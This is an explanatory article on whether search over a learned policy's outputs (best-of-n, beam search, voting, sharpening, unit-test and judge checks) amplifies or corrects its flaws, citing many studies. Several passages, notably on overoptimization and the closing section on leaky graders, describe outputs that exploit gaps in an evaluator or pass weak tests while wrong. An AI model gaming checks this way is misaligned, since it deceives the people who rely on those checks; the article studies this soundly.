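# Whether Search on Top of a Learned Policy Amplifies or Corrects Its Flaws

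## Policies, search and the ways a flaw can enter

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation, and a learned policy is one produced by training. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and the neural network in a Go program assigns one to every legal move. An operator can accept the policy's first output or use search, which is any procedure that uses extra computation at run time to generate, compare or revise the policy's proposals.

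Learned policies make mistakes, and they can have tendencies their developers did not want, such as using a trick to pass a test. Search may remove such a flaw or amplify it, meaning that the flaw appears more often in the output of search than in the raw output of the policy. Which happens depends on how search scores the policy's proposals, and basic probability theory can describe this dependence exactly.

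Search in this sense does not change the trained model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from methods that update a model's internal state during use, but notes that many systems now combine the two.

### The base policy and the evaluator

The base policy is the learned model without search. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a conditional distribution that gives every response y a probability for each prompt x. Search starts from this distribution, so its success depends heavily on coverage, the probability the base policy gives to good outputs. If good outputs are very rare, a search of modest size will usually not find one.

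The evaluator is whatever scores the candidates. It can be a test suite that runs a candidate program, or a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. In game programs it is often a value function, a learned estimate of the expected outcome from a given state. It can also be a vote among samples or the model's own judgement of its work.

The true reward is how good an output really is, for instance whether a proof is correct or a reply is helpful. The proxy reward is the imperfect evaluator score available to search. The gap between them varies by domain. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish programmatic checks from learned evaluators, which they treat as proxies whose validity depends on their training data and on how an operator uses them. Programmatic checks can also be wrong, since a test suite that covers only some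 inputs will pass some wrong programs.

Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a reward model by its average squared error over outputs drawn from the base policy. This average gives little weight to outputs the policy rarely produces, so a reward model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about a few unusual outputs. A large search is likely to come across them.

### Three forms of search

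Selection among samples is the simplest form of search. The system draws n complete outputs independently, and a rule picks one. Best-of-n keeps the output that the evaluator scores highest. Other rules take the most frequent answer or discard every candidate that fails a check.

Tree search scores outputs before they are complete. It branches at each partial text or sequence of moves and focuses computation on the branches that look promising, which can be much more efficient than drawing whole samples blindly. But Hariri and colleagues point out that once the search has pruned every route to a correct output, no later computation can recover it. Pruning is safe only if a failed check on a partial output proves that every completion of it is bad, and learned evaluators generally can't prove this.

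In extended reasoning, the model generates one long chain of text before it gives an answer, and may check or revise earlier steps along the way. There are no alternative candidates, so recovery from an early misconception depends on whether the model detects it later in the same chain. The evaluator is mostly the model's own judgement, which an outsider cannot observe as a score.

Many working systems are hybrids. A tree search, for example, may produce several finished answers and leave the choice among them to a vote.

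### Random, systematic and evaluator errors

A flaw in the final output can come from the policy or the evaluator. Policy errors can be random or systematic. Random errors vary from sample to sample, so a model that makes an arithmetic mistake on one attempt may get the sum right on the next. Systematic errors recur, as when a model misreads the question in the same way nearly every time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made this distinction measurable in *The Hot Mess of AI* by splitting a model's error into variance and bias. On a multiple-choice question, variance is the model's tendency to switch among options, and bias is its tendency to settle on a particular wrong one. In one experiment, they had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, answer each question in GPQA, a science benchmark, 320 times. They then averaged the model's answer probabilities over groups of up to 32 samples. Variance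 fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change.

Repetition cancels random errors but leaves systematic ones. The experiment tested only averaging, which is gentler than picking the single highest-scoring result. It also assumed that the model could start over each time. Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical for a system acting in the world, where it can seldom undo a step and try again.

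Errors in the evaluator can do damage even when the policy is mostly sound. Language models that act as judges, for instance, tend to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions. In best-of-n, evaluator errors matter only if they change the ranking. Overrating every output by the same amount does no harm, but overrating a single rare type of output can decide the result. An evaluator derived from the policy is more concerning, because it may share the policy's blind spots and approve the mistakes the policy is prone to make.

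### How search changes the rate of a flaw

A single identity covers these cases. Let P(y) be the probability that the base policy produces output y, and let w(y) be the factor by which search multiplies that probability. For example, w(y) is 3 if search makes y three times as likely, and 0 if search never returns y. Because the probabilities still add up to 1 after search, the average of w under the base policy is 1.

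Now let F be the set of outputs with some flaw. The probability that search returns a flawed output is the sum of P(y) × w(y) over all y in F, which gives:

P_search(F) = P(F) × (average of w within F)

Search therefore amplifies a flaw exactly when the average weight within F is above 1, meaning that flawed outputs are selected more often than the average output. If every sample contains the error, then P(F) = 1 and the average weight within F is 1, so selection cannot remove the error.

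The identity holds for any search that returns outputs the base policy could have produced. Search methods differ in how much one can know about the weights w in advance. In tree search, the weights depend jointly on the evaluator, the rule for expanding branches and when the search stops. With extended reasoning, one can usually work out the weights only afterwards, by comparing the model's answers with and without the reasoning.

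In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derived an exact formula for the best-of-n weights. The formula is simple when no single output is likely to turn up twice. Let u be an output's score quantile, the share of the policy's outputs that score below it. For this output to win, the other n − 1 samples must all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). The output can occupy any of the n places in the sample, so its weight is n × u^(n−1).

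This curve becomes very steep as n grows. An output must score above roughly the 83rd percentile to have a weight greater than 1 at n = 16, and above roughly the 94th at n = 64. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that about half of all selections at n = 64 come from the top 1% of scores.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for calculating how often best-of-n selects a flawed output. The highest of n scores falls below quantile b with probability b^n, so outputs that fill the ranking from quantile a to quantile b are selected with probability b^n − a^n. If 5% of samples are flawed and they always score lowest, they fill the ranking from 0 to 0.05 and are selected with probability 0.05^n. If they always score highest, they fill it from 0.95 to 1 and are selected with probability 1 − 0.95^n.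 If the flaw is unrelated to the score, the selected output is flawed 5% of the time, the same rate as without selection.

| Samples (n) | Flaw always scores lowest | Flaw unrelated to score | Flaw always scores highest | A fifth of flawed outputs score highest, the rest lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 5% | 19% | 3.9% |
| 16 | almost 0 | 5% | 56% | 15% |
| 64 | almost 0 | 5% | 96% | 47% |

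The last column describes a more realistic evaluator, which catches four in five flawed outputs and is completely fooled by the fifth. The rate of the flaw drops from 5% to about 2% with two samples, but it is back near 5% with five and keeps climbing with more. So the same evaluator corrects the policy under light selection and amplifies its flaw under heavy selection. Its average performance doesn't reveal this, because an evaluator that marks down 80% of flawed outputs looks good.

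How soon such a defect shows as n grows depends on how much of the ranking it affects. Gui and colleagues prove that if two evaluators differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, the expected true reward under best-of-n can differ by at most n × δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A defect in the top 0.1% can therefore change the expected reward by at most 0.01 at n = 10, but it can have a large effect at n = 1,000. A good result at a small n doesn't guarantee a good result at a larger n.

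### How far best-of-n can raise a rare flaw

Best-of-n can raise the probability of any flaw at most n-fold, which limits how common it can make a tendency so rare that nobody notices it when testing the base policy. The system can return a flawed output only if at least one of the n samples is flawed. If each sample is flawed with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than n × p. The formula of Sessa and colleagues gives the same bound, since it writes the weight of each output as a product of two factors, one of which is at most 1 and the other at most n.

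With n = 100, a tendency that appears in 1 of 10,000 samples can appear in at most 1 of 100 final outputs, even if someone built the evaluator to seek it out. An operator who wants that guarantee must first establish the base rate. Concluding with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples without a single instance.

The cap applies to any rule that returns one of n independent samples, and it limits benefits as much as harms. A correct answer that the policy produces once in 10,000 samples will be returned at most 1% of the time when n = 100.

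Repeated selection raises the cap. Sessa and colleagues observe that applying best-of-n to the output of best-of-n is equivalent to a single round with n² samples, so two rounds at n = 100 can make an output up to 10,000 times more likely. Selecting at every step of an answer has a similar effect. Choosing among 10 continuations at each of four steps can also multiply the probability of a particular result by up to 10,000, although the system never compares more than 10 candidates at once. Extended reasoning has no comparable limit, because the text the model writes as it reasons changes the probabilities of the answers that follow.

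### KL divergence

The usual single measure of how far search has moved the whole distribution of outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln w(y) over the outputs that search returns. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 when search has changed nothing. For best-of-n, many papers use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 3.2 at n = 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time, and the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every individual output is improbable, as with long texts. Even an accurate KL divergence is a poor measure of how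 much search has changed any particular flaw. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at a low KL divergence. For example, raising the probability of the rare tendency above from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, with all else in proportion, gives a KL divergence of less than 0.04 nats.

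### Goodhart's law

The idea that selecting on an imperfect measure can spoil it is older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark in discussing proxies for human values. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, and most people now know it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In search, the proxy reward is the measure, and selection makes it a target. Selection gives outputs that the proxy overrates more weight than their true reward justifies, and their share of the winners can grow as selection gets stronger. When this outweighs the benefit, further selection on the proxy lowers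 the true reward, an effect that Gao and colleagues measured and call overoptimization. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the true goal plus a random discrepancy, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy follows a normal distribution. If very large discrepancies are common enough, however, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, which are the ones best-of-n selects from.

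## Searching for the policy's most likely or most common answer

Some searches use no outside evaluator. They score each candidate by its probability under the base policy, so the score does not depend directly on whether the candidate is correct. Such a search helps only where good outputs are more probable than the alternatives. The result also depends on whether the search treats each distinct text as a separate output or groups together all texts that reach the same final answer.

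### Beam search and exact search

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a complete text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Greedy search looks for a probable text by taking the most probable token at every step. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes the main weakness of this method, the garden-path problem. A token that looks good at first may have only improbable continuations, and greedy search cannot go back.

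Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts. With a beam size of 10, it extends each of 10 partial texts by every possible next token, ranks the results by total probability and keeps the top 10. It stops when the most probable text in the beam is complete. It can still miss the most probable text overall if it discards the beginning of that text. Researchers call this a search error.

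Exact search always finds a model's most probable text. Every added token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so a partial text can only become less probable as it grows. Once the search has found one complete text, it can therefore discard every partial text that is already less probable. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used this property to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences, according to a neural translation model of the time. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation contained no words.

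| Search method | Translation quality (BLEU) | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Beam search scored well only because it usually failed to find the model's most probable translation. A beam size of 100 took ten times as long and still missed it for 53.6% of sentences. With a stronger model, the most probable translation was empty less often, but still for 25.8% of sentences. Requiring translations to be at least a quarter of the source sentence's length did not solve the problem either, because many of the most probable translations were then only slightly longer than that minimum.

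Earlier experiments had shown that wider beams could make translations worse. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that the best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, and that quality nearly always fell with wider beams. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered a Russian–English system's BLEU by more than 20 points, and 37.3% of its translations were empty. Adding a tuned per-word bonus to the search score recovered 22 points at the same beam size, so the wide beam did harm mainly because of the score being maximised.

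### Why the most probable text can be a bad one

A translation model can give an empty text a higher probability than any other single output and still rarely produce one when sampled, because good translations split their probability among many wordings. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfectly trained model can behave this way if its training data contain a little noise.

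In their example, a small fraction of the training data is noise, drawn evenly from 10 bad texts. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a bad text becomes the most probable output only when noise exceeds one third of the data. If a scientific abstract could be written in 2^100 equally good ways, a noise rate of about 8 in 10^30 is enough. Sampling from that model would almost never produce a bad text, but exact search would always return one. Best-of-n can make a bad text at most n times more likely, but this limit does not apply to exact search, which covers every possible text.

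Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight language model, with 1,000 prompts. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Most of the prompts for which the original model's most probable response was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer. This fits the explanation, since the probability was split among few good responses. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) describes a similar exception. Its models produced inflected forms of words, a task that usually has one right answer, and wider beams did not reduce their accuracy.

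This kind of search can bring out copying as well as empty outputs. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that wide beams found copies of the untranslated source sentence, and that filtering the training data greatly reduced the damage. Like empty outputs, copies have little variety, since each sentence has only one exact copy.

By contrast, exact search can correct errors that vary a lot. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model of 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. A sampled story would contain about 10 mistakes, and only about 1 in 38,000 would have none. But the most probable story has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong, so exact search would remove all the errors.

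### Majority voting and its limit

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples many responses to the same question, usually with written reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. This adds together the probabilities of all the texts that reach the same answer, so a correct answer is not at a disadvantage when its probability is spread across many wordings.

By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that a single sample gives that answer as the number of independent samples N grows. The most probable answer therefore wins almost every time when N is large. Accuracy on the question tends to 100% if that answer is correct and to 0% if it is wrong.

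Suppose a policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest spread thinly over many others. The wrong answer's average lead grows by 0.1 votes per sample, while the standard deviation of the lead grows only as 0.83 × √N, where N is the number of samples. With 64 samples, the average lead is 6.4 votes with a standard deviation of 6.6, and the correct answer wins about 17% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it wins less than 0.01% of the time.

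Now suppose the correct answer still has a probability of 30%, but ten wrong answers have 7% each. Voting is then right about 99% of the time with 64 samples, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. Voting removes errors that are scattered across many answers, but it entrenches an error when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. You can't tell from a model's average accuracy which kind of error it makes, because a single sample is right 30% of the time in both cases.

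*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) analyzes majority voting on questions with two possible answers. Voting helps on questions where each sample is right more than half the time and hurts where it is right less often than that. For example, two models might each answer 70% of questions correctly. If the first always gets the same 70% right, voting changes nothing. If the second has a 70% chance of being right on every question, a vote of three raises its accuracy to 78.4%, and more votes bring it closer to 100%.

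Liu shows that two samples per question, on a test set with known answers, can reveal much of this difference. If pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones, a vote of three is sure to be more accurate on average than a single sample. In Liu's experiments on two language benchmarks, one model was less accurate than another with a single sample but more accurate after voting.

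### Voting on hard science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a difficult benchmark of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

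Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because some gains were very large. The largest loss on a single question with Qwen was 47 percentage points, and the largest gain was 66. Bahuguna fixed the main predictions in advance and confirmed them on 151 questions held back for that purpose.

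These percentages make voting look worse than it was overall, since a question that loses one point counts as much as one that loses 47. Llama's results are also weak evidence, because random guessing would score 25%. But the harm to individual questions matters if an operator could predict it and skip the vote. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%. Bahuguna estimates that Qwen could realistically gain about 10 to 12 points over a single sample.

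None of three confidence signals identified the harmed questions well enough to capture this improvement. The most obvious signal is agreement among the samples, but when at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples agreed least. Accepting the leading answer after eight samples if agreement was high, and otherwise taking the full vote, saved computation but did not improve accuracy. Bahuguna has no explanation for why agreement was so uninformative.

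The second signal was the model's average uncertainty over all the tokens in a response. Only one of a response's roughly 600 tokens gave the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was. The third signal avoided this problem by measuring how strongly Qwen favoured its chosen option at the answer token itself. By then the model was almost always certain. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, it typically favoured its answer over the next option by hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning had already settled the answer. Across the whole benchmark, this signal was slightly higher for correct answers, but it did not differ detectably among competing answers to the same question.

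The study does not establish how voting affects reasoning models. Bahuguna tried to test three, but one was unavailable on the hosting service and the other two often reached the output limit that the budget allowed before answering.

Other evidence suggests that stronger models also repeat their errors. Bahuguna cites an experiment in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Sixty per cent of their errors were on questions where their answers stayed highly consistent across different wordings. The experiment reworded the questions instead of resampling answers to the same prompt, so it does not directly measure the effect of voting.

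In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined cases where the vote settled on a wrong answer. They used separate runs to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes at those rates. The simulation reproduced nearly all of the observed agreement for five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with open-ended answers. Most of the false consensus came from the model's stable tendency to give particular wrong answers, so more samples from the same model would only reinforce them.

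### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Sharpening makes probable texts more probable but doesn't always return the most probable one. It raises the probability of each complete text to a power α greater than 1, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier notation, search multiplies the probability of a text y by a weight proportional to P(y)^(α−1). Setting α to 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and as α grows the result approaches exact search.

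According to *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), this helps when the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong one but less probable than all the wrong ones combined. In the two voting examples, if each answer corresponds to a single text, setting α = 4 raises the correct answer from 30% to 97% against ten wrong answers at 7% each, but lowers it from 30% to 24% against a wrong answer at 40%.

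Sharpening complete texts differs from the common practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a text can begin in two ways. The first has one possible continuation, giving a text with a probability of 40%. The second has three, each giving a text with a probability of 20%. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights the openings by 0.4² and 0.6², so it chooses the second 69% of the time. Sharpening complete texts weights them by 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², so it chooses the first 57% of the time.

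Computing the sharpened distribution exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates it by repeatedly revising a draft. The method picks a random position, regenerates the text from there and accepts or rejects the new version according to the relative probabilities. It generated roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with α = 4, are percentages of problems solved in mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA Diamond).

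| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened complete texts | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

These are large gains for a method that never checks an answer, although low temperature alone provides most of them. Later work reduced the computation needed. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports equal or better accuracy at up to 17.6 times the speed, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports results that match or exceed those of a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics, question answering and code.

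However, the samplers may work for a different reason than their designers gave. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that with realistic amounts of computation, the samplers do not reach the sharpened distribution and mostly keep the most probable candidates. On MATH500 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 70.6%, while a simple procedure that kept the 4 most probable of 16 partial texts after every 64 tokens scored 70.0%.

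Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH500, but the base version began producing responses that were too short. Short texts tend to have higher total probability, which also caused the empty translations. The approximate samplers had avoided this problem because they didn't fully reach the sharpened distribution, much as beam search had avoided empty translations by failing to find the most likely output.

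Sharpening can also make voting less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight responses per problem and weighted their votes to mimic sharpening with α = 4. This scored lower than equal weighting in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, for a small Nvidia model on olympiad-level mathematics.

Sharpening does damage because it acts on each text before the votes are added up. Suppose three lines of reasoning, each with a probability of 15%, lead to the correct answer, and one with a probability of 25% leads to a wrong answer. An equal vote favours the correct answer by 45% to 25%. Sharpening with α = 4 gives the wrong answer about 2.6 times the weight of the correct one, so the wrong answer wins. Yang and colleagues prevented most of the damage by weighting responses by their probability rank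 and limiting the advantage of the highest-ranked ones. This method improved on equal votes in five of the nine combinations, and its largest loss was one percentage point.

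## Selecting answers with a pass-or-fail check

The system draws samples from the base policy until one passes an outside check, or gives up after N attempts. The check may be a proof checker, a second language model acting as a judge, or a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Unlike voting, this method can select a correct answer that the base policy gives less often than some wrong one, provided that the check accepts the correct answer and rejects the more common wrong one.

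Most checks make two kinds of mistakes. A false negative is a correct answer that the check rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. False negatives mainly waste computation, because a later correct sample may still pass. False positives are more serious, because the search ends with a wrong answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives limit the accuracy of repeated sampling, no matter how many attempts the model makes.

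### The precision ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this limit. Take a single question and assume that the samples are independent. Let a be the probability that a sample is correct and the check accepts it, and let s be the probability that the check accepts a sample, correct or not. The search succeeds on attempt i if the check rejects the first i − 1 samples and sample i is both correct and accepted, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1) × a. Adding up these terms for attempts 1 to N gives the total probability of success:

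S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the check's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is the chance that at least one sample passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. Since precision does not depend on N, success cannot exceed a/s. Iyengar shows that the same formula holds if the system draws all N samples and picks at random among those that pass.

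Suppose that 10% of samples are correct and the check accepts 90% of correct answers, so that a = 0.09. If the check also accepts 10% of wrong answers, they add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to s, and the ceiling is 0.09/0.18 = 50%. If it accepts only 2% of wrong answers, the ceiling is 0.09/0.108 = 83%.

| Attempts (N) | Success if no wrong answers pass | Success if 2% pass | Success if 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
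| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 38% | 36% | 31% |
| 20 | 85% | 75% | 49% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 83% | 50% |

With few attempts, a leaky check does nearly as well as a perfect one, so a small trial can make a leaky check look better than it is. The check in the last column both corrects the policy and amplifies one of its flaws. Wrong answers fall from 90% of raw samples to 50% of final outputs, but wrong answers that can pass the check rise from 9% to 50%. These are also the errors an operator is least likely to notice, because they have already passed the obvious test.

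The ceiling is lower on harder questions. If only 1% of samples are correct and 2% of wrong answers pass, the ceiling drops from 83% to 31%. Difficulty varies widely in practice. Iyengar analysed published samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 128 competition problems from the benchmark MATH. The model solved the average problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage after 10 attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

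With thousands of samples per problem, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) reached 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%. A check that never passes a wrong answer could turn almost all of that coverage into correct answers. When Iyengar simulated checks that passed some wrong answers, accuracy levelled off while coverage kept rising.

False negatives matter most when there is no second attempt. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Iyengar found that a coding agent resolved 32.5% of issues with a single attempt. Submitting the result only if a language-model check approved it lowered this to 25.1%, because the check rejected some correct fixes.

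### What passes weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured false positives on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task. The researchers checked the programs with the original unit tests, then used much larger sets of hidden tests to find which of the passing programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Most of the false positives came from a minority of tasks with poor tests.

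Weaker models had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. Even with unlimited samples, a weaker model often could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

Iyengar found what looks like the opposite pattern across 17 models on HumanEval. The share of a model's wrong programs that passed the tests rose with its accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, their wrong programs pass at rates of 1.5% and 31%, and every correct program passes, then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each is more likely to pass.

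The same tests therefore remove a smaller share of errors as the base policy improves. If an operator measured a test suite's false-positive rate with last year's model, the rate for this year's model is probably higher. The operator could compensate by raising the passing threshold if the scores were graded, but a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no such threshold.

A wrong program that passes its tests can also do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this by giving 1 point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four models they plotted, even if computation cost nothing, and with a high enough penalty the best number is zero.

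The best number of attempts is finite because questions differ. On any single question, each new sample is as good as the last, so the ratio of right to wrong among the returned answers is the same for every N, and extra attempts either always help or always hurt. Across many questions, a search solves the easy ones within a few attempts and uses the rest on hard ones, where a larger share of the passing programs are wrong. With a penalty of 4 points, another attempt is worthwhile only on questions where precision is above 80%.

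### When more judges lower precision

If the check is a language model, taking the majority verdict of several judges works well when they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of those answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges.

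Let T_1 and F_1 be the probabilities that one judge accepts a correct answer and a wrong answer, and let T_k and F_k be the same probabilities for a majority of k judges. If a share p of samples are correct, the precision ceiling with k judges is:

p × T_k / (p × T_k + (1 − p) × F_k)

For a given p, the ceiling depends only on the ratio F_k/T_k. Asking k judges instead of one therefore lowers the ceiling exactly when F_k/F_1 is greater than T_k/T_1, meaning that the majority rule multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones.

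In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are persuasive and fool each judge 75% of the time, while the other 40% fool each judge 5% of the time. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts all the persuasive ones and rejects the rest. If the judges all accept the same 90% of correct answers, so does the panel. When 40% of samples are correct, the ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, then falls from 56% with a single judge to 50% with the panel.

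A higher false-positive rate alone does not make the panel worse. If each judge instead accepts each correct answer 60% of the time, independently of the others, a very large panel accepts all the correct answers. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel still accepts more wrong answers than a single judge.

Real judges behaved differently on two benchmarks. Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine, drawing a judge at random from the eight each time. On MATH-500, using the majority raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, which was proportionally more than the rise for correct answers, from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, but measured success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points overall. On GPQA, the science benchmark, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge. The extra verdicts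 raised success by 1.2 points with 4 samples and 4.8 points with 64.

An operator can't tell which case applies without some questions whose answers are known. Iyengar proposes measuring the error rates on a small labelled set and using the formula to choose the number of samples and judges. On new questions, this method came within a percentage point of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the most judges, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

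### Checking every step

In tree search, the evaluator also has to judge partial answers. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a simple version, a beam search that ranks partial solutions after each reasoning step by an evaluator's score instead of by their probability under the model. They tried two kinds of evaluator, one that estimates how likely a partial solution is to lead to the correct answer and another that judges whether each step is correct.

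They compared the coverage of this search with that of plain sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Guided search was clearly better when each method produced one complete solution. Its coverage grew more slowly with more solutions, and plain sampling had overtaken it in every setting by the time each method had produced 32. The table gives the results for one model, DeepSeekMath 7B, with the first kind of evaluator.

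| MATH problems | Coverage advantage of guided search, 1 solution | Coverage advantage of guided search, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Level 3 | +21.3 points | −15.6 points |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Level 5, with no training on that level | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

Guided search had an advantage in the comparison because it generated eight candidates at every step for each solution it kept. To find out why it still fell behind, Yu and colleagues had the model complete each partial solution from the failed searches several times. They counted a partial solution as viable if any completion reached the correct answer. In 77–89% of the failures, the policy had produced viable partial solutions, but at some step the evaluator discarded all of them.

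Plain sampling doesn't discard unfinished solutions, so an unusual but correct approach can survive a low score. The evaluator's mistakes do the most damage on hard problems, where only a few candidates are viable and misjudging them is enough to make the search fail. Choosing candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, helped in every setting and raised the share of selection steps that kept a viable candidate by up to 11.8 percentage points.

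Yu and colleagues did not test larger evaluators, which might prune more accurately. Coverage also overstates how well plain sampling would work in practice, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right. A final check still has to pick out that solution, and if the check is imperfect, the precision ceiling would apply again.

### Program search and leaky graders

Most of the false positives described so far are accidents in which the policy's failed attempt at the task happened to pass the check. A search that builds on its own outputs that passed earlier can also develop outputs that exploit a gap in the check.

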